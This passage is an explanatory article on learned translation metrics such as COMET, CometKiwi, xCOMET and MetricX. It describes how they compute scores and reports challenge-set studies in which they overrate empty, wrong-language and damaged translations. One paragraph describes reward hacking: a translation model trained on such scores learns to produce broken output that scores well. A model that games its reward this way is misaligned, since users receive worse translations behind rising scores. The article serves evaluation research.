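# When learned translation metrics give high scores to broken translations

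## How a learned metric turns a translation into a score

Bilingual people judge machine translations most reliably, but they are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation's quality. For many years the usual metric was BLEU, introduced in 2002, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. A good translation gets a poor BLEU score if its wording differs from the reference, and neural translation systems produce many such translations. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a neural network to predict human ratings of translations. A metric trained this way is called a learned metric.

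Scores from learned metrics match human ratings much better than BLEU scores do. Yet some of these metrics also give fairly good scores to translations that stop halfway, leave out a sentence or are in the wrong language. Both can be true because of how the metrics produce scores and how researchers check those scores.

### One sentence, from text to number

In this example, the source is the German sentence *Der Zug nach Graz fährt heute um neun Uhr ab, aber der Speisewagen bleibt geschlossen.* A translation system produces the candidate, the text to be scored, which is *The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed*. There may also be a reference, written by a human translator, such as *Today's train to Graz departs at nine; its restaurant car will stay shut*. Each segment gets one score. A segment is usually a sentence, though recent test sets use whole paragraphs.

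A tokenizer first cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so *Speisewagen* may become *Speise* and *wagen*. The tokens go into an encoder, a large network pretrained to fill in hidden tokens in raw text from about a hundred languages. For each token, the encoder produces a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the text around it. Since one network handles all the languages, texts with the same meaning should get similar vectors whatever their language. In practice the match between languages is rough, as Rei and colleagues concede.

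The metric then condenses the token vectors into one fixed-length vector and passes it to a regressor, a small network that outputs a single number. For the example about the train to Graz, that number might be 0.86.

Training is ordinary regression on many segments, each with a human rating y. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average of (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the model's output. No step counts sentences, identifies the language or checks whether each source phrase was translated. The metric penalises a missing clause only to the extent that translations with missing clauses got low ratings in its training data.

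### Separate texts and joined texts

COMET, in its regression form, encodes source, candidate and reference separately and averages the token vectors of each. This leaves three vectors of equal length: s for the source, h for the candidate (from "hypothesis", an older word for it) and r for the reference. The regressor receives them in this combination:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

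The semicolons join the lists end to end, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and the bars stand for the absolute difference. When the candidate and reference mean the same thing, |h − r| should be small. Rei and colleagues left out the source vector on its own because adding it improved agreement with human judgements in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those pairs, and their intuition was that the reference matters most. Because of the averaging, a candidate of ten tokens and one of forty both become a single vector of the same size, and x has no entry for length.

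*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does quality estimation (QE), which means scoring from the source and the candidate alone, without a reference. It joins candidate and source and sends the pair through the encoder as one text. The encoder's attention mechanism, which mixes information between tokens, then works across both languages, so the vector for *closed* can already depend on *geschlossen*. The model blends the encoder's layers in learned proportions, takes the vector of a special marker at the start of the input and maps it to a score with a two-layer network. In principle, a *Speisewagen* without a counterpart in the English can affect that vector, but whether it does depends on training. The input contains only the two texts, so it doesn't specify which language the user wanted.

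The names COMET-22 and CometKiwi can refer either to competition entries or to the simpler models that people download. The competitions are run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which holds them for both translation systems and metrics. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that combined a model trained on one kind of human rating with a second model derived from another kind. The CometKiwi entry pooled six models for one task and eleven for another. For downloads, the README of *COMET*, the software from the translation company Unbabel, lists wmt22-comet-da as the default model for scoring with a reference translation and wmt22-cometkiwi-da as the standard one for scoring without. Larger versions of CometKiwi followed, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, and *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that they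 improved correlation with human judgements by up to 10 points.

Later metrics do both jobs with one model. The network in *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) takes the candidate followed by the source, the reference or both. It outputs a score and labels each piece of the candidate as sound or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and a formula turns those labels into a second score. If a reference exists, the model runs three times, and the final score is a weighted sum in which the source-only run counts least: 1/9 for the source only, 1/3 for the reference only, 1/3 for both together, and 2/9 for the score computed from the error labels.

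MetricX is Google's family of metrics. MetricX-24 was trained on a mix of examples with both source and reference, with only the source, and with only the reference, so a single model handles all three cases. The 2025 version is built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, also add the names of the two languages to the input, partly so that the model can identify when untranslated source text is appropriate.

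### The ratings underneath

Most training data are direct assessments (DA), in which a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100 for how well it keeps the meaning and how well it reads. The raters are mostly not experts, and some are stricter than others. To adjust for differences in strictness, researchers usually convert each rating into a z-score, which is its distance from that rater's average, measured in that rater's standard deviations. WMT gathered DA ratings from 2015 to 2023 for nearly 50 language pairs.

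Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the more careful procedure. Professional translators mark the type and severity of every error in the candidate, and the score is the sum of the error weights, so lower is better. A minor error generally counts 1 and a major one 5; Guerreiro and colleagues add a critical grade at 10. Suppose the candidate for the train to Graz omits the dining car, which is a major error, and contains two clumsy phrases, both minor. Its MQM score is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. This annotation is expensive, and WMT has it for only seven language pairs, from 2020 on. In 2024 WMT added a compromise, ESA, in which expert raters mark the errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

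For xCOMET, Guerreiro and colleagues had about a million DA samples but only 176,000 MQM samples. The MQM samples included errors they had created themselves, because critical errors were so scarce in the real annotations.

### Scales, signs and input limits

Current COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET models give scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect translation. Unbabel describes a score near 0 as no better than random chance in the README. COMET models from before 2022, including the reference-free wmt20-comet-qe-da, instead predict z-scores, which have no fixed bounds and can be negative. A 0.4 from an older model therefore can't be compared with a 0.4 from a newer one.

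MetricX predicts an MQM error total, so lower scores are better and 0 is the best. According to the model card of Google's *MetricX-24 (XL)*, the software clips the output to the range from 0 to 25. At WMT, higher scores are supposed to be better, so Juraska and colleagues flip the sign of their MQM predictions before submitting them, which turns a 7 into −7. The xCOMET formula converts the same 7 to (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72. MetricX-25 no longer clips at 25, because a long paragraph can have more than 25 points of errors.

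Each metric also has an input cut-off, a limit on the number of tokens it can process, and text beyond it may not count towards the score. This matters most for long documents. Documentation of these limits is incomplete. Google trained MetricX-23 on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens and warns of unpredictable behaviour well above that. The mbrs library, which outside developers maintain, sets a limit of 1,536 tokens for MetricX-24. Unbabel gives no figure in its README.

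| Metric | Input besides the candidate | Scale | Better | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (wmt22-comet-da) | source and reference | 0 to 1 | higher | none given in the README |
| CometKiwi | source | 0 to 1 | higher | none given in the README |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | 0 to 1 | higher | none given in the README |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | 0 to 25 | lower (higher if the sign is flipped) | 1,536 in mbrs |
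| MetricX-25 | source, with or without reference | 0 upwards, no cap | lower (higher if the sign is flipped) | base model takes up to 128,000 |

The last entry is the capacity of Gemma 3. It is no evidence that the metric works well at such lengths.

### The defects

A translation can break in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to mix up. The examples below are all candidate translations of the German sentence about the train, and the requested language is English.

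| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Source content is missing | *The train leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed.* |
| Addition | The candidate has content that the source lacks | *The train to Graz leaves from platform four at nine today, but the dining car remains closed.* |
| Truncated translation | The text stops before the source is finished | *The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the* |
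| Off-target output | The text is in another language, or copies the source | *Le train pour Graz part aujourd'hui à neuf heures, mais la voiture-restaurant reste fermée.* |
| Hallucination | Fluent text detached from the source | *The hotel has a heated pool and serves breakfast until ten.* |

Some authors call omission undertranslation and addition overtranslation. Truncation is a form of omission in which the end of the translation is missing, usually because the translation system stopped generating too early. With an input cut-off, the fault is in the metric, which discards the end of a candidate that may be complete. Guerreiro and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when a system gets stuck repeating a phrase, and they call this type oscillatory.

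### How researchers check a metric, and what slips through

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same candidate translations, most of which come from systems entered in the WMT competition. The xCOMET test set, for instance, had 4,500 English–German segments, with output from 15 systems across its three language pairs.

At the level of segments, one asks whether the metric prefers the candidate that the raters preferred. A common measure is a form of Kendall's tau:

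τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair of translations is concordant when the metric puts them in the same order as the raters. For English–German in 2019, Rei and colleagues report 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best of their COMET models, which means that 62% and 71% of pairs were concordant. These pairs were easy to order because the organisers had kept only those whose ratings were more than 25 points apart. Newer measures include pairs with closer ratings and give credit for recognising ties. On these measures, MetricX-25 scores about 55% for English–German, with or without a reference translation.

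Ranking whole systems is easier than scoring single segments, because the metric's errors on segments partly cancel out when averaged over a test set. The largest MetricX-24 model, run without a reference, scores 0.884 for English–German on a measure of system ranking and 0.525 on the measure for segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking systems, while established metrics that use a reference did better on segments.

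None of these figures depends much on how the metric scores rare broken translations. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 candidates, one of which is a hallucination. Comparing every candidate with every other gives 499,500 pairs, and the hallucination is in 999 of them. Suppose also that the metric orders 70% of the remaining pairs correctly. Its accuracy over all pairs is then 70.06% if it correctly ranks the hallucination last, and 69.86% if it ranks the hallucination first. The worst possible mistake about the hallucination therefore lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the gap between neighbouring entries in many competitions.

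Training also gives the hallucination little weight. Suppose the metric is off by 0.1 on each ordinary candidate and by 0.85 on the hallucination. The ordinary errors then contribute about 0.0100 to the average squared error and the hallucination about 0.0007, so small improvements on ordinary sentences can reduce the average far more than fixing the hallucination would. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that learned metrics are trained mostly on valid machine translations and behave worse in unusual cases as a result.

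If anything, one hallucination in a thousand overstates the rate for the best systems in widely spoken languages. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2022 count of five hallucinations in more than 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system. But the rate can exceed 10% for some language pairs with little training data, and hallucinations that frequent would begin to show in the average score.

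Guerreiro and colleagues tested this more directly, on about 3,400 German–English translations with many hallucinations and other errors. They measured how well each metric separates hallucinations from the other translations using AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn hallucination scores below a randomly drawn other translation. For hallucinations wholly detached from the source, the largest CometKiwi had an AUROC of 0.834, so it got roughly one such comparison in six wrong. COMET-22, which uses a reference, reached 0.878, and the larger xCOMET reached 0.964. Across all types of hallucination, however, the larger xCOMET did slightly better with the source alone (0.902) than with both source and reference (0.890). They suspect that the model relies too much on words a hallucination happens to share with the reference.

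### Three uses of a score

How much such mistakes matter depends on how people use the score. The oldest use is reporting, where a developer averages the scores over a test set and publishes the average or uses it to compare two systems. If the hallucination among the 1,000 candidates gets 0.85 when it should get 0, the average rises by 0.00085, which is too small for anyone to notice.

A single scoring error matters more when a metric is used to select translations. In QE reranking, a system generates several candidates for one source and keeps the one that a QE metric scores highest. If seven of eight candidates are sound and score between 0.80 and 0.86, but the eighth is broken and scores 0.88, the user gets the broken one. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a reference-based metric scores each candidate using the others in place of the reference, and the system keeps the candidate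 with the highest average. The two methods can easily be combined. An example in Unbabel's README starts with 1,000 candidates for each source and uses CometKiwi to keep the best 100 for the MBR step. As the number of candidates grows, the system is more likely to select one that the metric overrates.

The third use is training, where the score serves as a reward and the translation model's weights shift to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a certain kind of broken output scores well, the model produces more of it, and a defect that was once too rare to matter in the reported average becomes common. The score then rises while the translations get worse, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

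## Scores for empty, random and wrong-language text

The simplest way to test how a metric scores broken output is to give it text that plainly isn't a valid translation, such as an empty line, an unrelated sentence or a good translation into the wrong language. Researchers already know these should score low, so they don't need to collect new human ratings. Under the direct assessment guidelines, for example, an empty line should score 0 because it keeps none of the source's meaning.

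A score above 0 is not always a serious mistake. If a metric gives 0.35 to an empty line and about 0.85 to real translations, it correctly ranks the empty line below them and just doesn't use the bottom of its scale. But if it gives the empty line 0.80, someone who sees only the score can't tell that the translation is missing.

### Empty lines and random sentences

Zouhar and colleagues ran this test on the 2023 WMT test sets with version 2.2.2 of the COMET software and the two standard models, wmt22-comet-da (COMET-22 below) and wmt22-cometkiwi-da (CometKiwi). Their normal translations came from Online-A, one of that year's translation systems. They first replaced these with empty lines. For random text, they used the human reference translations from the 2022 test sets in shuffled order, so each candidate was a fluent sentence in the right language but about something else. Finally, they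 also shuffled the words within each of those sentences.

| Metric and language pair | Normal translation | Empty line | Random sentence | Random sentence, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, English–German | 0.837 | 0.335 | 0.373 | 0.244 |
| COMET-22, English–Chinese | 0.862 | 0.392 | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| COMET-22, German–English | 0.855 | 0.353 | 0.334 | 0.264 |
| COMET-22, Chinese–English | 0.803 | 0.374 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
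| CometKiwi, English–German | 0.800 | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.232 |
| CometKiwi, English–Chinese | 0.791 | 0.319 | 0.341 | 0.325 |
| CometKiwi, German–English | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.447 | 0.307 |
| CometKiwi, Chinese–English | 0.787 | 0.467 | 0.391 | 0.385 |

Most of these scores are low, though not the lowest. On average, COMET-22 gives an empty line less than half the score of a normal translation, and the order is right in every row. The weakest result is CometKiwi's score of 0.537 for empty lines in German–English, which is about two thirds of its normal score and well above its score for a random English sentence.

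Averages don't show individual cases. Across eight language pairs and 12,861 segments, an empty line outscored Online-A's translation 21 times with COMET-22 and 25 times with CometKiwi. Eight of the 25 CometKiwi cases were among only 550 German–English segments, a rate of 1.45%. A system using CometKiwi to choose between Online-A's translation and an empty line would have returned the empty line for those eight segments. Some of the eight translations may have been very bad, but Zouhar and colleagues don't report their quality.

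*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) compares each original translation with an unrelated translation and with a word-shuffled copy of itself. All the metrics consistently scored the original higher, but this ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores were.

### Empty strings across many metrics

Three researchers at the National Research Council Canada extended these tests to metrics outside the COMET family. Their Metric Score Landscape Challenge is a challenge set, a collection of awkward cases that WMT sends out with its test data for the developers of competing metrics to score. It is mainly meant to supply the poor translations that the competition lacks.

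In *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)*, Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023) submitted output from half-trained translation systems in four language pairs. They came across the problem of empty strings by accident, because a competing system had returned nothing for 14 Hebrew–English segments. In each of them, the source and the reference were both a single full stop.

| Metric | Average score for the 14 empty candidates | Range over all the Hebrew–English news data |
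|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.796 | 0.287 to 0.995 |
| CometKiwi | 0.647 | 0.261 to 0.902 |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 0.917 | 0.291 to 0.994 |
| xCOMET (ensemble), no reference | 0.899 | 0.290 to 0.998 |
| MetricX-23 | −25.597 | −25.618 to 0.198 |
| MetricX-23, no reference | −24.546 | −24.557 to 0.848 |
| MaTESe | 0 | −25 to 0 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 to 100 |

The xCOMET scores are high in absolute terms. MaTESe, which marks errors in the candidate, gave its best possible score, presumably because an empty line has no words to mark. But a missing full stop does little harm, so these cases are weak evidence that the metrics overlook omissions. They show more clearly how little the metrics agree, since MetricX-23 scored the same 14 candidates almost at the bottom of its range.

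In *MSLC24*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024) built test cases with empty text. For English–German, they took ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten short phrases and ten longer segments, each with its German translation. In one test they left the candidate empty, which is the most extreme omission possible. In the other they left the source and reference empty and used the German text as the candidate, as if a system had produced it with no input.

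COMET-22 gave fairly sensible scores, which fell as the missing or invented text got longer and were near the low end of its range when a whole sentence was missing or invented. MetricX-24 and xCOMET, however, gave middling to high scores to empty candidates. When the source was empty, MetricX-24 scored some punctuation marks, words and phrases above every real translation in the WMT news data. GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a large language model for a score, usually gave its lowest score but occasionally its highest. BLEU always gave 0, as did chrF, which compares short character sequences with the reference. These results worried Knowles and colleagues because WMT had used MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL, which are closely related to two of the affected metrics, to decide which translation systems would get human ratings that year.

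*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), the latest edition, repeated both tests with ten Japanese–Chinese items of each length and found the same problem in newer metrics. MetricX-25 scored empty candidates around the middle of its range, again higher where less text was missing. The entry mr7.2.1, a prompted version of the Gemma 3 language model, gave most empty candidates very low scores but put some in the top half of its range. When the source was empty, mr7.2.1 gave every candidate its minimum score, but Polycand-2 and UvA-MT gave higher scores to longer invented translations, and some of those scores were near the middle of the range for real translations. Ten items of each kind are enough to flag a metric for closer testing, but not to estimate how often it fails.

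### Nonsense from half-trained systems

Real broken output is seldom empty. The challenge sets also contain translations from early stages of training, when a system still produces repetitive nonsense. In 2023, Lo and colleagues found that MaTESe ranked some of these weak systems in reverse order. They also found that Calibri-COMET22, a recalibrated version of COMET, gave each of two scores more than 200 times in English–German, though neither was its minimum or maximum. The most frequent score from ordinary COMET appeared seven times on the same data. The repeated scores went mostly to the weak systems, so the pattern was not visible in the competition entries alone.

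The worst case in 2025 was UvA-MT, which scores a translation by how probable its tokens are according to Gemma 3. It gave a Japanese–Chinese system whose output was almost entirely unreadable a high overall score, about the same as those of the strong WMT entries. A possible reason, which Knowles and colleagues don't test, is that language models assign high probability to repetitive text. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had trouble ranking the weakest systems. All of these comparisons call for caution because the metrics scored the weak systems on whole documents but the WMT entries on shorter segments, whose scores the researchers then averaged.

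### The right meaning in the wrong language

Wrong-language text is a harder test than empty text because the candidate can be an excellent translation apart from its language. Zouhar and colleagues took Online-A's translations of the same English source into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. They used COMET-22 to score each set against a reference in the requested language, then replaced the set with the translations into the other two languages.

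| Candidate | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian text | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian text | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese text | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Random sentence in the correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

In all six swaps, the wrong-language text outscored both the empty lines and the random sentences in the requested language. That order is defensible, since the swapped text at least conveys the source's meaning to someone who can read it, but some of the scores are too high. Chinese text in place of Russian gets 0.536, which is low enough to stand out in a report, but Russian in place of Ukrainian gets 0.807, only 0.025 below the correct output. Zouhar and colleagues also scored 22 English–German systems from 2019, and the second-best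 was 0.024 above the ninth. A system that answered every Ukrainian request in Russian could therefore pass for a slightly weaker Ukrainian system.

Zouhar and colleagues left CometKiwi out of this experiment because it has no reference from which to infer the language. Knowles and colleagues included it in 2024. They took ten English segments to be translated into German, with three candidates each: a second human translation into German, a mixture of German and Spanish that preserved the meaning, and a human translation into Spanish. The counts below include ties.

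| Metric | Uses a reference | German scored at least as high as Spanish | Mixture scored at least as high as Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| xCOMET | yes | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| xCOMET | no | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| MetricX-24 | yes | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| MetricX-24 | no | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CometKiwi | no | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
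| GEMBA-ESA | no | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

CometKiwi scored the Spanish text above a correct German translation in six of the ten cases. xCOMET made no such mistakes with a reference and four without one, while MetricX-24 made none either way. But almost all the learned metrics usually scored pure Spanish above the mixture, even though the mixture contained some of the requested language. GEMBA-ESA was the exception, but in Japanese–Chinese translation it scored pure English above a mixture of Chinese, English and Japanese in all five cases.

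The 2025 edition tested only English text and an English–Chinese mixture, in 18 segments to be translated from Japanese into Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT scored the English above the mixture in 17 segments, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. The MetricX-25 result is surprising because its developers add the names of the two languages to its input. All the reference-based metrics except MetricX-25 always or almost always scored the mixture higher, as expected, because its Chinese parts came from the reference. The test included no correct translation, so it can't show whether any of these metrics would score English above good Chinese. Knowles and colleagues also concede that the proper score for mixed text depends on who will read it.

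Giving a learned metric a reference translation reduces the problem but does not remove it. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how metrics score deliberately contaminated text, reports violation rates for wrong-language text of 0.12 for the largest xCOMET and 0.14 for the largest MetricX-24, where 0 is best. The rate for chrF was close to 0. Simply going back to chrF would be a mistake, however, because its violation rate was 0.98 when the contamination consisted of swapped names, against 0.27 and 0.23 for the two learned metrics.

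### Why the scores come out this way

Zouhar and colleagues point to the training data to explain COMET's scores for empty text. That data probably included no empty candidates with a human rating of 0, so COMET wasn't trained to score them near 0. Empty candidates should all get the same score, but their scores vary with the source segment.

Two of their other experiments show how easily accidents in the training data affect a learned metric's scores. In one, they retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples, and the average score for an unchanged set of test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. In the other, they put the year of the competition in front of every training translation. Human ratings had averaged 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. After training, the same test translations averaged 0.737 with "2019" in front of them and 0.749 with "2021",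 so the metric had learned to use a cue unrelated to the quality of the translation.

Wrong-language text scores well because the encoder is multilingual. A Russian sentence that means the same as the Ukrainian reference gets a similar vector. BLEU and chrF avoid this error because they count only shared words or characters.

Similarity between languages can't fully explain these scores, because the score depends on which language replaces which. Russian text gets 0.655 when the user wanted Chinese, but Chinese text gets only 0.536 when the user wanted Russian. COMET also compares the candidate with the English source, and the Russian text may be more similar to it, though Zouhar and colleagues don't investigate this.

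CometKiwi receives neither a reference translation nor the name of the requested language, so nothing in its input indicates that a fluent, accurate Spanish translation should score lower when another language was requested. A translation model trained on such scores may learn to translate into the wrong language.

### When identical text gets different scores

In 2024, Knowles and colleagues also found that a metric can give the same translation two different scores. WMT's metrics had scored some of their translations twice, once in the challenge set and once in the main competition. Many metrics gave identical scores both times, and CometKiwi's differed by at most 0.1% of its range, which rounding can explain. But one score from PrismRefMedium changed by 98.9% of its range.

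They trace part of this inconsistency to unclear instructions. WMT asked for a score for each segment but didn't specify whether a metric could use the surrounding text. YiSi-1 weights words by how common they are in the whole test set, so its scores shifted by up to 4.4% of the range when the test set changed. PrismRefMedium probably works on documents or parts of documents, but the challenge set had no document boundaries. Such differences may be intentional. Users could anticipate them if the rules about context were clearer and the data marked document boundaries.

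Other differences look like technical faults. The reference-free version of MetricX-24 changed its score for the same segment by up to 7.3% of its range, possibly because of batch size and hardware. In a small test of Spanish vocabulary, it reversed its ranking of two terms for peanut butter when it scored them again. COMET is much steadier, and its scores moved by less than a millionth when Zouhar and colleagues changed the batch size or the processor.

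The software version matters far more for COMET. The same COMET-22 model scored the same English–Chinese translations 0.911 in version 1.1.2 of the package and 0.862 in version 2.2.2. This 0.049 difference is about twice the penalty for translating into Russian instead of Ukrainian. Python 3.7 users get the old version even if they ask for the latest.

### Fixed scores, language checks and reporting

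For empty output, Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to 0 before averaging. Suppose Online-A had returned nothing for 5% of the English–German segments, and suppose the remaining segments kept their average of 0.837. COMET-22 would then report

0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.335 = 0.812

With the empty lines set to 0, the average is 0.795. Knowles and colleagues note that it is debatable whether no translation is better than a wrong one, but a score of 0 matches usual practice in human evaluation. At a minimum, they want developers to state how their metrics treat empty strings.

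For wrong-language output, Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identification program first and giving 0 to anything in an unexpected language. The correction is larger here. If 5% of the Ukrainian translations were in Russian, COMET-22's average would fall from 0.832 to 0.831 without the language check and to 0.790 with it. They also advise computing BLEU or chrF alongside COMET, since a translation in the wrong language scores close to 0 on them, especially if its script differs from the reference's.

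In a manual comparison of automatic scores and human judgements, *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, found that language identification successfully flagged text in the wrong language. It is less reliable for closely related languages, where COMET's own penalty is also smallest, and some languages with little data have no good identification program. Another option is to tell the scoring model the target language, as the evaluation prompt in *North Small Translate* (2026) does. That prompt treats a translation in the wrong language as an error that covers the entire text. However, the 2025 result for MetricX-25 suggests that naming the language in the input may not be enough.

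To make scores comparable between papers, Zouhar and colleagues released a small program, sacreCOMET. It generates a one-line signature listing the Python version, COMET version, numerical precision and model, and it finds the right paper to cite. They had checked 417 papers that cite COMET and found 50 that reported scores without naming the model. The signature includes precision because lowering it can make the metric much less accurate. When they converted the model's numbers to 8-bit integers, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs ranked in the same order as by human raters fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. Reducing the precision from 32 to 16 bits did not cause this problem. For metrics whose scores vary from run to run, Knowles and colleagues suggest reporting an average over several runs.

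WMT has adopted some of these practices. For its 2026 score-prediction task, WMT (2026) requires a model card with every submission and includes the target language in every test item's identifier, which gives developers the information that CometKiwi lacks. COMET-22 is still among the planned baselines. The organisers will again send challenge sets to all participants, but performance on them won't count towards the official results.

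## Deliberately damaged sentences, and retraining a metric on them

Empty lines and random sentences are extreme cases. A broken translation usually gets most of the sentence right but leaves out a phrase, repeats a word or changes a number. To test whether a metric detects such errors, researchers damage a copy of a good translation in one way and check whether it scores lower than the original. The two versions are called a minimal pair because they differ in only one respect. For example, in *The train to Graz leaves at nine today, but the dining car remains closed*, researchers could delete *to Graz* to test for omission or replace *nine* with *ten* to test for wrong numbers.

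The simplest measure is accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the damaged copy scores lower. But accuracy counts a drop of 0.001 the same as a drop of 0.5. A metric could reach 100% and still lower its score more for a doubled word than for a wrong number, so comparing the size of the drop across defects is also useful.

### Repetition, omission and unrelated text

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, the largest early collection of such pairs. They took 100 sentences of 15 to 25 words in each of ten languages, including French, Hindi and Japanese, and translated them into English with Google Translate. They checked every translation by hand, corrected or replaced those with critical errors, and then made up to 35 different changes to each one, which produced about 31,000 pairs. The changes include spelling mistakes, wrong tenses, missing words, false names and shuffled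 words. The severity of a change is *minor* if a reader can still easily recover the meaning, *major* if some detail is lost, and *critical* if crucial information is missing or false.

They tested 14 metrics. Seven, including BLEU and chrF, compare the candidate's words or characters with a reference. Five others use neural networks for the comparison. Of these, COMET and BLEURT learn from human ratings, while BERTScore, BARTScore and Prism rely on general language or translation models. The last two, COMET-QE and Prism-QE, need no reference. COMET-QE is an earlier metric from the developers of CometKiwi.

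Overall, BLEU ordered 78.7% of the pairs correctly, COMET 94.8% and Prism 98.9%. Of the reference-free metrics, Prism-QE ordered 97.6% correctly and COMET-QE 85.2%.

| Change to the translation | Severity | COMET, accuracy in % | COMET-QE, accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word appears twice | minor | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Last word appears four times | minor | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | minor to major | 91.5 | 80.7 |
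| Prepositional phrase removed | major | 95.5 | 80.2 |
| Main verb removed | critical | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Noun removed | critical | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Subject removed | critical | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| Name removed | critical | 98.5 | 91.3 |
| Word added that changes the meaning | critical | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| Words shuffled | baseline | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Unrelated translation | baseline | 100.0 | 55.6 |

In the last two rows, COMET-QE always scored a sentence below the original when its words were in random order, but it could hardly distinguish a correct translation from a fluent sentence about something else. A metric that ignored the source and scored only the English would get about half of the unrelated pairs right, and COMET-QE got 55.6%. The lack of a reference can't be the whole explanation, since Prism-QE, which also uses no reference, got 94.8%.

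The omissions fit the same pattern. Removing a verb, a noun or the subject usually leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and COMET-QE caught at least 94.7% of these. Removing an adjective or a prepositional phrase often leaves a grammatical sentence that is missing a detail, and there it caught only about 80%. The contrast is clearest for additions. A doubled word at the end of a sentence looks odd, and COMET-QE caught 99.1% of these. In one critical addition, *plants* became *power plants* in a request to leave plants in their natural environment. The result reads well, and COMET-QE caught only 69.7% of changes of this kind. The metric seems to have reacted mainly to bad English, though Karpinska and colleagues describe its behaviour as difficult to explain.

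### How far the score falls

To compare metrics with different scales, Karpinska and colleagues express each drop as a fraction of the drop for an empty candidate:

z = (score of original − score of damaged copy) / (score of original − score of empty candidate)

Suppose the original scores 0.80, the damaged copy 0.70 and an empty candidate 0.30. Then z is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, so the defect lowers the score a fifth as much as leaving out the whole translation. A value above 1 means the damaged copy scored lower than the empty candidate. Since most of the metrics don't accept an empty string, the researchers used a single full stop instead. They call the ratio a rough estimate because it depends heavily on how each metric scores that full stop.

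COMET-QE's average z was between 0.46 and 0.72 for repeated words and 0.41 for two neighbouring words in the wrong order, but only 0.16 for a false name or a reversed negation. Karpinska and colleagues also found that COMET-QE was more sensitive to repetition and misspelling than to an entirely unrelated translation. If someone uses it to choose between a candidate that ends in *duty free free* and one that names the wrong person, it will tend to score the second higher, although a reader can fix the repetition at a glance and may never notice the wrong name. In 88% of cases, COMET-QE also scored a sentence higher without its final full stop.

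The other neural metrics lowered their scores substantially for unrelated and shuffled text, with z between 0.44 and 2.20. But all of them were poor at weighing severity. Every metric reacted more to a word harmlessly repeated four times (z from 0.086 to 0.72) than any metric did to a wrong number (z from 0.0038 to 0.07). Accuracy hides this problem almost completely, because a metric gets full credit for lowering its score by even a tiny amount.

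### Truncated text and misplaced errors

DEMETR's omissions are short, and its sentences are no longer than about 25 words. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed more text and also tested longer passages. They started with a human-written text, which they scored against a second human version if the metric needed a reference. They then damaged the first text by increasing amounts. A metric failed if its average score over the whole data set did not fall steadily as the damage grew.

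They ran the truncation test on several tasks, and the results depend on the task:

- **Single-sentence translation.** On 1,000 German–English pairs from WMT, all the metrics passed.
- **Paragraph translation.** On 100 Chinese–English paragraphs from TED talks, with seven sentences on average, some metrics failed. One was Prism-QE.
- **Summarisation.** On summaries of news articles, BERTScore and some versions of BARTScore failed, as did the older word-matching metric ROUGE.
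- **Open-ended writing.** On passages from Wikipedia, the default version of MAUVE failed. MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

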